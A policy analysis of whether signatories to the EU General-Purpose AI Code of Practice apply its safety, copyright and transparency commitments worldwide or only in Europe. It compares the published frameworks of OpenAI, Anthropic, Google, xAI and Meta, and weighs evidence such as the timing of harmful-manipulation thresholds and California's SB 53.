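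The definition requires an impact on the EU market, but that impact can come from harm to public health or security, and the definition does not restrict where that harm occurs. An epidemic that began in Brazil could easily qualify because of its effects on European trade and travel. The broad reading is therefore wrong about which harms count, but it often leads to the right conclusion about which precautions a signatory must take.

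The two readings differ most over what happens when a model fails its risk assessment. Measure 4.2 starts by ruling out further use of the model until the risks are acceptable, and a signatory may have to keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it. Since "the market" is the EU market, a literal reader could conclude that the signatory may withdraw the model in Europe and keep selling it in Brazil. But Brazilian customers would then still be using the model before its risks were acceptable.

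Here too it matters whether the risk can cross borders. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing it only in the EU would leave Europeans exposed to anyone with access elsewhere, so the systemic risk would not be acceptable on either reading. A signatory that kept selling such a model in Brazil would probably break its commitment. If the problem was that the model manipulated European voters through a particular app, withdrawing that app in Europe could well be enough, and keeping it available in Brazil might not break the commitment.

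The best interpretation is therefore that signatories promise to control the systemic risks of any model they place on the EU market, wherever those risks arise, including when the model is used abroad. They do not promise to protect people in other countries from harm that has no significant effect on the EU. The code requires little or nothing for models with no connection to the EU market, although the word "developing" leaves some doubt about whether this includes models that a signatory has not yet released.

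This interpretation is not official. The European Commission says the Signatory Taskforce is meant to facilitate "a coherent application of the Code", so the taskforce would be a natural place to discuss the question. A published summary showing that signatories had settled it would be much better evidence than an argument from the Code's wording.

### One model sold in the EU and Brazil

Suppose a signatory to all three chapters trains a systemic-risk model in the United States, keeps the parameters private, and starts selling access in the EU and Brazil on the same day. Training in the United States does not exempt the company from any part of the code, because it has placed the model on the EU market. How much a Brazilian customer benefits varies by chapter.

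**Safety and security.** The customer gains most from these commitments. Before launch, the signatory has to evaluate the model, decide whether its risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. If it has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the model will refuse them in Brazil as well. The customer also benefits when the signatory protects the parameters against theft, and from whatever it publishes about its Framework and the Model Report.

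The customer may not get safeguards that the signatory runs separately from the model, such as filters on user inputs and model outputs. The signatory could technically switch these on only for European traffic, although this would be hard to justify for risks that cross borders. The customer also cannot expect the signatory to look for harms specific to Brazil. If the safeguards fail, the AI Office can act on the failure as a breach of EU law, but it has no mandate to protect Brazilian customers as such.

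The Code's copyright commitments can indirectly benefit customers outside the EU. Signatories undertake to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in ways that infringe copyright. If they do this through training, a Brazilian publisher that uses the model is less likely to print a copied passage by accident. If they do it with a filter on the European service, the publisher doesn't get that protection. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, but this restricts customers more than it helps them.

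Brazilian authors and website owners have more to gain than Brazilian customers. The signatory trained this model on one set of data, so its crawlers should have respected robots.txt files on Brazilian sites too. Authors can also use the complaints procedure, which Peukert and Castets-Renard open to "affected rightsholders" without requiring them to live in the EU. A Brazilian author who found that a crawler had ignored a robots.txt file would have good grounds for a complaint.

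**Transparency.** Customers outside the EU gain least from this chapter. The documentation describes the same model they use, but signatories promise it only to the AI Office and to companies that build for the EU market. A Brazilian company that makes software for Brazilian schools cannot rely on the 14-day deadline for answers unless it also plans to sell that software in Portugal, which makes it a downstream provider. AGORA's copy of the chapter also has signatories publish contact details for such requests and encourages them to consider publishing the documentation itself, and companies in any country can use what is published.

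The customer's position changes if the signatory sells a different version in Brazil, such as one with weaker safeguards. The signatory cannot treat this version as a separate model if both come from the same pre-training run. Under Measure 7.1 (Samwald et al.), signatories must describe in the Model Report the versions they make available on the market "and/or" that are in use, including differences in safeguards, so the Brazilian version should appear there. The AI Office would learn about it, but Brazilian customers might not, since the signatory can publish a summary with sensitive details removed. Independent evaluators might not see this version either, because the access that signatories have to give them after launch is to the most capable version on the EU market and a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which need not include anything sold only in Brazil.

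If the signatory started selling in Brazil three months before it did in the EU, its deadline for the full risk assessment and the Model Report would still be the EU launch. Monitoring after release, as the glossary defines it, would also begin only then. Before that, the signatory would have to run lighter evaluations, which can include automated tests, at stages set out in its Framework. On the broad reading of Measure 4.2, it would also need to find the risks acceptable before any Brazilian customer used the model. On the narrow reading, Brazilian customers could spend those three months using a model that had not yet been through the full process.

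## Choosing evidence that separates worldwide from EU-only practice

The code's wording lets signatories limit some commitments to Europe, and only evidence about what they do can show whether they do so. Much of the available evidence fits several explanations. A company that publishes a safety policy may be following the code, an older promise or a Californian law, and the policy would look much the same in each case. The most useful evidence would look different if one of those explanations were wrong.

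### Four possible findings

For one practice at one company, an investigation can end in four ways.

| Finding | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Worldwide because of the code | The practice starts after July 2025 and reaches customers everywhere; similar companies that did not sign lack it; no other law or earlier promise accounts for it |
| Worldwide for other reasons | The practice reaches customers everywhere, but it is older than the code, non-signatories share it, or another law requires it |
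| EU-only | People outside the EU do not get what people inside it get, for the same model at the same time |
| Not observable | The practice happens inside the company, or only the AI Office sees the evidence |

Results can differ between a company's practices, so a single verdict on Google or OpenAI would be misleading. The first two findings can also overlap, for example if a company had already planned a new test but ran it a year earlier because of the code.

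A "not observable" finding should not count as evidence for "EU-only". Signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so not finding a report on a company's website is very weak evidence about whether the company wrote one or which customers benefited.

### Four comparisons

#### Before and after July 2025

Dates are an easy way to test whether the code caused a practice, but they are better at ruling the code out than at showing it was the cause. A practice that appeared in late 2025 could also be a response to events in California, where a working group convened by the governor published its final report on the most advanced AI models in June 2025, a month before the code was published. The California State Assembly describes SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as a bill to implement that report.

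Dates are imprecise evidence of when a company responded to the code. Drafting took many months and included consultation with industry, so a company could have adapted before July 2025. The public may also learn of a change late. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, but a public summary can follow months later.

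#### Signatories and non-signatories

Comparing signatories with non-signatories can show only what signing adds, because the AI Act applies to both. Even that effect is hard to isolate, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already did most of what the code asks would have had to change the least. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories, but companies that disclose more may be more willing to sign.

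Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives much stronger evidence when it covers their practices both before and after July 2025. If signatories change after that date and similar non-signatories do not, a long-standing difference between the two groups cannot explain the change. But there are few companies to compare. Meta is the main large American developer of systemic-risk models that refused the whole code, so anything peculiar to Meta could distort the result.

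#### Customers inside and outside the EU

Comparing a provider's service inside and outside the EU is the only direct test of whether its practice differs by location. A researcher could open accounts in Portugal and Brazil, send the same requests to the same model on the same day, and compare the answers, terms of use and available features. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researcher would have to repeat each request many times before treating a difference in answers as real.

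A company that offers the same product in an EU country and a country outside the EU could still be breaking a commitment in both. A difference between the two could come from European privacy law rather than the code. Customers also can't see how a company tested a model before launch or how it protects the model's parameters.

Documents written for Europeans are weak evidence that a signatory treats them differently. OpenAI, for example, has a help page that guides customers through the AI Act, but those customers may well be using the same model as everybody else.

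#### The company's stated reason

A company's explanation for what it does is most useful as evidence when it gives the company no credit. OpenAI (2026) describes its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", which is a plain admission that law prompted the document. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the code, it said the code advances values it had "long" championed. This may be true, but it is also what a company would want its customers to believe.

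Stated reasons can also be incomplete. A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on the wider discussion that informed the framework links to material from the British government, Anthropic, OpenAI and two other organisations, but not to the code. Yet Google uses the phrases "risk acceptance determination" and "post-market monitoring", which are prominent in the code's safety and security chapter. The second is a standard term in EU product law, so the wording suggests European influence but doesn't prove that the code was the source.

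More of this evidence may appear in signatories' changelogs. The code requires a changelog that explains how and why a signatory updated its Framework, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own within 30 days of any material update.

### Rival explanations and their dates

The companies' own safety frameworks are the oldest alternative explanation for their practices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts on 19 September 2023, almost two years before the code was published. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers have published such policies, including Meta, which refused to sign the code. The fact that a company has a framework is therefore not evidence that the code changed anything.

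The company frameworks may even have influenced the Code. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for regulating advanced AI around the world. If a rule copies what companies were already doing, it is easy to mistake their compliance for an effect of the rule.

The second rival explanation is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies voluntarily agreed at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These commitments have no territorial limit comparable to the AI Act's, so they could explain worldwide practice better than the code does. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed them among the commitments behind its work on risk.

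Among laws, California's SB 53 is the most important alternative explanation for worldwide practice. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), those with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it, and report on the risks of internal use. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish information similar to what they must give regulators under the AI Act. SB 53 is therefore often a better explanation than the Code when a signatory publishes its safety assessments worldwide.

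A signatory too small to fall under California's strictest duties would give clearer evidence of the code's effect. Mistral AI is the most likely candidate among the seven signatories that probably have systemic-risk models, but a researcher would first have to check its revenue and training compute.

Two other state measures matter mainly for later evidence, since neither can explain a practice from 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53 but with more detailed frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. In Illinois, a bill that would add third-party audits was awaiting the governor's signature in May 2026, according to CIO Dive. A company that starts commissioning audits in 2027 might be doing so because of the Illinois bill.

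These rules also resemble one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation recur across American and international rules. A practice in one of those four areas will almost always have several possible causes. Better evidence would be a practice that the code includes and the other rules do not.

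### Why one document cannot be credited to one law

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to be both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of its Framework under the code. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework likewise serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". METR (2025) offers companies a model framework drawn mainly from the code, with additions from SB 53 and older company policies.

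If a company has two reasons to write a document, readers cannot tell from its existence which reason would have been enough on its own. OpenAI might have published the same text for California alone. It published the text nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could impose fines under the AI Act, so the date does not help much.

A reader can sometimes trace individual parts of such a document to one law. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which matches SB 53's list of risks. The harmful manipulation category matches the code's list and has no equivalent in SB 53. Independent evaluation also helps distinguish the two, because the code generally requires outside evaluators for new models, whereas SB 53 requires companies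 only to disclose whether any were involved.

### A worked example: harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means, roughly, using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a scale or in a setting where the damage could be severe, for example to interfere in an election. It is one of the four systemic risks that signatories to the safety and security chapter must always consider. It is a good test of whether signatories apply the Code worldwide because SB 53 leaves it out and most company frameworks did not cover it in early 2025.

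The table draws on the companies' own documents and on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) from November of that year.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Up to July 2025 | After July 2025 | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No threshold for it | Exploratory threshold from 22 September 2025 | General safety framework |
| OpenAI | Yes | Not among the categories in its April 2025 framework | Covered in May 2026, without risk tiers | Document written for regulators |
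| Anthropic | Yes | Considered and left out in May 2025 | Covered by July 2026 at the latest | Document written for regulators |
| xAI | Yes | No framework in the comparison | No separate category in its August 2025 framework | No change found |
| Meta | No | Not among its priority risks on 14 July 2025 | No later framework in the comparison | No change found |

#### Google

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the February 2025 version as covering misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. In September, ten weeks after the code was published, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. Google had signed the code by the start of August.

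The threshold is in the framework Google uses for its frontier models generally. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Google commits to assessing a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers, and does not limit this commitment to releases in Europe. If Google launched a model in Brazil three months before the EU, it would still have to assess the model before the Brazilian launch, which the narrow reading of the code does not require.

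Google DeepMind also provides some evidence of practice. A representative told Axios in September 2025 that the company had developed new evaluations for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) later described an experiment that randomly assigned people to a model that tried to steer them or to a comparison group without AI, and measured their attitudes before and after. Findings about a model's ability to manipulate people apply wherever Google sells the model.

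The evidence that the code led Google to add the threshold is good but not conclusive. The timing fits, and SB 53 cannot explain the addition. But Google attributed the September update to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice, and researchers could have persuaded it to add the threshold even without the code. Google probably applies the threshold worldwide, and the code is a plausible partial cause.

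#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The 15 April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's general safety policy, tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that OpenAI dropped manipulation from the policy that month. The article is a weak source because it is a short news summary, but the Future of Life Institute's list of categories is consistent with it.

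Manipulation reappeared as a risk in the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI sets out three capability tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach exploratory. If Marchetti is right, OpenAI removed the category from its own policy shortly before the code was published, then covered it again in a document for regulators. That is stronger evidence of legal influence than Google's addition, and the code is the obvious candidate because SB 53 does not require the category.

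Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern. In May 2025, the company decided that AI's persuasive abilities were "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, seven months after the code, but the thresholds it listed in July 2026 still did not cover manipulation, while its Frontier Compliance Framework did. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of that framework did not list manipulation among the risks. The company may have added the category later, or left it out of the announcement, which was about a Californian law that does not require it. Either way, the framework's coverage of manipulation is newer than the code, because the framework did not exist before December 2025.

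A document written for regulators is good evidence of why a company adopted a practice, but it does not show that the company follows the practice only in the EU. OpenAI applies its processes to covered models that it has "deployed externally", and Anthropic describes its framework as covering its frontier models. Neither company limits its description to Europe.

The kind of safeguard matters more here because tests before release apply to a model wherever it is sold, whereas a company can monitor some countries more closely than others after release. OpenAI thinks monitoring may be better suited to manipulation than tests. It could look for election interference mainly in Europe, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. The code probably led OpenAI and Anthropic to make the written commitment, but these documents don't show where they carry it out.

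#### xAI and Meta

xAI signed the safety and security chapter, but its framework of 20 August 2025 was organised around malicious use and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions a model's tendency to deceive users, which is related, but no category for manipulation on a large scale. Signing did not lead every company to cover the risk publicly within a few weeks. xAI could have covered it in material for the AI Office, and the Commission was lenient with signatories in the first year.

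Meta's framework gave priority to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons. It is dated only four days after the code's publication, so it effectively shows Meta's practice before the code. A fair test would compare Google's September framework with one that Meta wrote at about the same time or later. If Meta had also added manipulation without having signed, there would be less reason to think the code led Google to add it, though the AI Act could still have influenced both.

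### Ranking the sources

Sources differ in how much it would cost a company to mislead readers, and in whether anybody else can check them. For the question of what a company does, a sensible order is:

1. Findings by a regulator. The AI Office's findings would concern EU law, however, so they might say nothing about customers elsewhere.
2. Tests that outsiders can repeat, such as the same requests sent from two countries, and evaluations by independent experts with access to the model.
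3. Company documents with legal force, including contracts and the frameworks that SB 53 requires.
4. Voluntary policies and reports that carry dates and version numbers. The company can change these, but outsiders can compare the versions.
5. Summaries by third parties. The Future of Life Institute's comparison is a good way to find differences, although it describes the documents as they stood in November 2025.
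6. Announcements and statements to the press. Anthropic's two lists of risks for the same framework show how incomplete these can be.

A statement can move up this order when a company uses one document to comply with several laws. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, so a promise about manipulation that it probably made for Europe is now in a document that California can enforce. OpenAI could therefore be fined in California for breaking that promise, unless a court there decided that the state's power covers only the risks listed in SB 53.

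## Checking the safety and security practices

The code's safety and security commitments are the most likely to apply worldwide. It is also hardest to tell whether companies follow these commitments because of the code, so assessing them starts with what companies were already doing before July 2025.

### The baseline before the code

The best baseline is a 2025 Oxford study by Stelling and colleagues. They used the third draft of the code, which had sixteen safety and security commitments, compared with ten in the final text. For each measure, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages describing something similar. They drew on safety frameworks and model cards, which are company reports on individual models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

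If a signatory now follows one of those measures worldwide, the code is probably not the main reason. But the study is a limited baseline. The researchers were looking for precedents, and a relevant passage could cover only part of a measure. They said they were not assessing legal compliance, and they compared what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies did. The final chapter also differs from the third draft, so anyone using the study has to check each match against the final wording.

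Other evidence from before the code supports this. In March 2025, METR (2025) compared company policies and found that their common elements included plans for internal and external oversight and for updating the policy over time, both of which later appeared in the code. METR also found substantial differences. Cohere, which later signed the code, emphasised risks in particular domains over catastrophic ones, and xAI relied more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the frameworks that companies had announced by November 2025 dated from that year.

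The code's supporters hoped it would change existing practice. Its safety and security chapter can be "a starting point for global standards", according to a statement in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, apparently by the chapter's drafters. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the chapter, expected to see effects by mid-2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published new or revised frameworks between September 2025 and May 2026, but California's SB 53 took effect in the same period, so the code may not be the reason.

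### What outsiders can check

#### The Framework

The AI Office receives the whole Framework, and the public sees at most a summary. A signatory can easily write a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but it would find it much harder to confine the processes in that document to Europe. Signatories have to set out when they will run lighter tests during development, which safeguards they will need at each tier of risk, and when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and a company that trains one model for all its markets does this work once.

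The Commission also seems to expect a wide scope. According to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in April 2026 that the code obliges Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". His remark is not formal guidance, but it fits the broad reading of the chapter better than the narrow one.

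#### Summaries of Model Reports

In Measure 10.2, the chapter's main promise to the public, signatories undertake to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

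A signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office. The new model qualifies if:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences;
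- the signatory knows of nothing else that would materially raise the risk.

A small, cheap version of an existing flagship model would often qualify. If all of a signatory's models qualify, it also does not have to publish a summary of its Framework.

A missing summary is therefore weak evidence of a breach. It would be stronger evidence if the model were the company's most capable so far, because that model would probably score higher than any reference the company could choose. Even then, the company could argue that publication was not necessary to reduce systemic risk. The chapter does not specify who decides whether it was necessary, so the signatory presumably decides first and the AI Office can challenge the decision.

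A signatory that posts a summary on a website would find it hard to limit it to the EU. It could more easily publish nothing about models it sells only outside the EU. A researcher could check for this by listing a company's recent models and seeing whether those not sold in the EU also lack a public safety report.

Many companies were already publishing such reports, usually under the name "system card". The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies have to give the AI Office. But the AI Office gets considerably more information than a typical system card contains. The European Commission requires signatories to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, an account of how they decided to proceed, and a high-level description of how they intend to develop the model over the next six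 months. A detailed system card is good evidence that a company informs the public everywhere, but it does not show that the company has met its reporting commitment to the AI Office.

#### External evaluation

Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they have to treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The evaluators should get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The code treats at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases.

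Confining these tests to Europe would make little sense, because the results describe the model itself. The evaluators that companies name are also outside the EU. Anthropic says it has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, and OpenAI names the same two government bodies. Britain and the United States would want to test these models even if the EU had no code, so their involvement is better evidence that the practice is worldwide than that the code caused it.

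A signatory could more easily limit the access it gives evaluators after release, for instance by accepting only applicants based in the EU. It has to publish its criteria for choosing them, so this is one of the few commitments in the chapter that anyone can check on a company's website. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. If a signatory rejected an evaluator in Brazil because of location, that would be direct evidence of EU-only practice.

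#### Security of model weights

Signatories must protect a model's parameters, also called its weights, at least against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They also commit to encrypt stored weights, review who has access at least every six months and inspect the places where they keep the weights, or to achieve the same protection by other means.

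Security is the hardest practice to confine to the EU, since a thief needs only one copy of a model, and the hardest to verify. Outsiders can see certificates, rewards for people who report security flaws, and the company's own description, but none of these shows whether its security would stop a well-funded attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently and had done worst on the security of model weights, which is a reason to doubt any company's confident statements about its security. Good security would also not be evidence that the code caused it, because CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it examined, including the American ones, require good security.

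#### Responsibility for risk

Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the measures are adequate. A signatory could meet this requirement by having a board committee oversee the risk, the executives who run research or products manage it, and an executive who runs neither monitor that work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this measure as the one most in need of clarification and offers a detailed checklist. Outsiders could apply the checklist to published Frameworks, where signatories are supposed to describe who is responsible.

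A company usually has one main board, but a multinational often has a European subsidiary with its own directors and can make that subsidiary the provider in the EU. OpenAI has done this, so the commitment is easier to limit to the EU than the code's wording suggests.

### What each company has published

The table covers the seven signatories that probably have systemic-risk models, with Meta for comparison. "None found" means no such document or wording appears in the public evidence, but the AI Office may have received unpublished material.

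| Company | Main public document | Wording on territory | Separate document for regulators | Change after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | In a few places | Yes, for the EU and California | New document; manipulation covered; Irish board given an oversight role |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | None found | Yes, for California and other rules | New document; manipulation covered; regular Risk Reports |
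| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | None found | No | Threshold for manipulation; stricter security level |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | None found | None found | None found |
| Mistral AI | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None found | None found | New framework about three weeks after signing |
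| Meta (did not sign) | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | None found | None found | Not applicable |

#### OpenAI

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced its intention to sign the code and described it as a framework for complying with the AI Act. It took the same view in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for both the EU code and SB 53. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

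The two documents overlap, but OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and that policy does not depend on a legal threshold for training compute. If OpenAI withdrew from the code, it would by its own account still have a reason to test its models before release.

OpenAI does not state in its Frontier Governance Framework whether its safety processes apply only in the EU or worldwide. Its statements about territory there concern narrower matters, and the table shows what these would mean for a customer in Brazil.

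| Subject | What OpenAI writes | Effect for a customer in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models as California defines them, and systemic-risk models under the AI Act | Benefits if the model meets either definition |
| Release decisions | A model whose remaining risk is too high "is not deployed" without more safeguards | Same protection, since OpenAI names no country |
| Updating the Model Report after a material change | Applies to models "subject to the EU AI Act" | Benefits only if OpenAI also supplies the model in the EU |
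| Legal responsibility | OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for covered models in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU code | No company named |
| Board oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes" | No equivalent named in this document |

The AI Act's compute threshold for covered models is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be covered only under the European definition. OpenAI sets no territorial limit on its risk assessment of covered models, so on paper the Brussels effect could give Brazilian customers a more formal assessment. The practical gain is probably small, because OpenAI might well have tested the same model under its Preparedness Framework.

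The release rule is also broader than the narrow reading of the code requires, because OpenAI makes no exception for markets outside the EU.

OpenAI comes closest to an EU-only practice in its oversight. The board of its Irish subsidiary has the role that the code gives to a supervisory body. OpenAI does not explain in the framework whether that board could stop a launch, or how it would oversee a model that other parts of the group develop. Oversight is not entirely separate, since material changes to the framework go to both the Irish board and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Still, OpenAI names a specific board in the framework that a European regulator can hold responsible, but does not name one for a regulator elsewhere, such as Brazil's.

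The framework also seems to fall short of the code. The code lets signatories replace measurable risk tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four it names. Harmful manipulation is one of those four, so the lack of tiers for it looks like a gap. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the code generally requires outside evaluation. The framework also doesn't estimate when OpenAI expects to reach higher risk tiers, which the code requires. Because this is a public summary, the full version at the AI Office might contain the missing parts. If it does not, OpenAI is falling short everywhere, including in the EU.

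OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) explains how the company's work supports the code, but most of the safety practices it describes are older than the code. OpenAI writes that it has tested models before release, published system cards and brought in outside testers "for years". The only clearly new safety practices in the post are the Frontier Governance Framework and programmes that give vetted organisations access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The company's help page for European customers, *EU AI Act*, links to its general collection of system cards and safety evaluations. There is no sign of a separate European set.

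OpenAI probably tests its models the same way for all customers before release, and probably did so before it signed the code. The code is more likely to have changed how the company documents this testing and who is responsible for it in Europe.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has also separated its compliance document from its voluntary policy. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it wrote that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". A company has an interest in presenting its safety work as voluntary, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy goes back to 2023, which supports the claim.

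Anthropic also changed its voluntary policy after signing the Code. AI News reported that the revised Responsible Scaling Policy includes Risk Reports and external review. Anthropic says it publishes these reports every three to six months, and that they cover the risks of its systems and its decisions about whether to keep developing and deploying them. Independent outsiders can review the reports, and the public can read them in any country, so in that sense they are worldwide.

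The code could have influenced this, since signatories have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The similar timing is only weak evidence, though. Anthropic lists the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Seoul commitments, but not the EU code, as the commitments related to its public reports. A company that releases models often could also reasonably choose a six-month cycle without the code.

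#### Google

Google is the simplest case because it uses one framework for everything. Anything it adds for the EU becomes part of its general policy for frontier models, unless it writes in an exception. However, outsiders cannot tell which parts Google considers legally required and which it could drop at will.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, nine months after the code, introduced a stricter security level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raises expectations around insider threats and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The code requires signatories to plan for the same two groups when they set their security goal, so the change matches the code more closely than a general promise to improve security would.

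This is still modest evidence, because insiders and criminal groups are obvious threats to any company with valuable software and were recognized as such before the code. According to the same post, the clearer structure of version 3.1 makes it easier to see how Google puts some of its regulatory obligations into practice. The new security level and the September 2025 manipulation threshold make Google the signatory most likely to have changed its worldwide policy partly because of the code.

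#### Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also dates Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework to 2025. Stelling and colleagues could already use public documents from both companies for their study of the code's third draft, so the companies' safety policies belong to the baseline. Microsoft and Amazon may treat these policies as their public Frameworks under the code, much as Google does, but neither has said so as clearly as OpenAI has.

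Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. Their commitments as signatories cover the models they provide themselves. If Anthropic's Claude refuses a dangerous request in Amazon's cloud, that is evidence about Anthropic's safeguards but almost none about Amazon's.

There is little evidence to examine for Mistral AI. The Future of Life Institute left it out of its comparison, along with Microsoft and Amazon, and Mistral has no known safety framework. If it published one now for all its models, the code would be a much more likely cause than it was for companies that already had frameworks in 2023. Not publishing one could have an innocent explanation, such as the exemption for similarly safe models. Mistral also releases many models for anyone to download, and the code's security commitment ends once a model's parameters are public.

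#### xAI

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so this is the only part of the code on which anyone can judge it as a signatory. It dated its framework 20 August 2025, about three weeks after the Commission announced the first signatories. The timing might suggest that signing prompted the document. But METR had already compared an xAI policy in March, so the company was probably developing an existing policy further.

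The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company frameworks with the code's measures on decisions and responsibility, and it lists no oversight body for xAI. On that evidence, xAI's public framework did not meet the commitment to assign responsibility for risk. The comparison dates from November 2025, when the Commission was still lenient with signatories, and xAI may have told the AI Office more than it published. xAI's later documents will be harder to interpret, because the company could have written them to comply with California's SB 53 rather than the code.

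#### Meta as a comparison

Meta had a framework without signing the code, and the Future of Life Institute could compare it with the code's measures on identifying, treating and governing risk. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which covers safeguards and security, includes Meta alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute lists a framework for each of these five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. At least in this small group, a company's home country is a better predictor of whether it has a framework than whether it signed the code.

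Meta's governance is also unclear in places, since its framework refers to a leadership team without making clear who is on it. The comparison found a similar weakness at xAI, which did sign, so it offers little evidence that signing quickly improved how companies assign responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic published their compliance documents later, and a comparison with a newer Meta framework would be fairer.

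Meta is a poor comparison for the security of model weights because it has released many of its models for download, and public weights don't need protection from theft.

### Weakened commitments and failures

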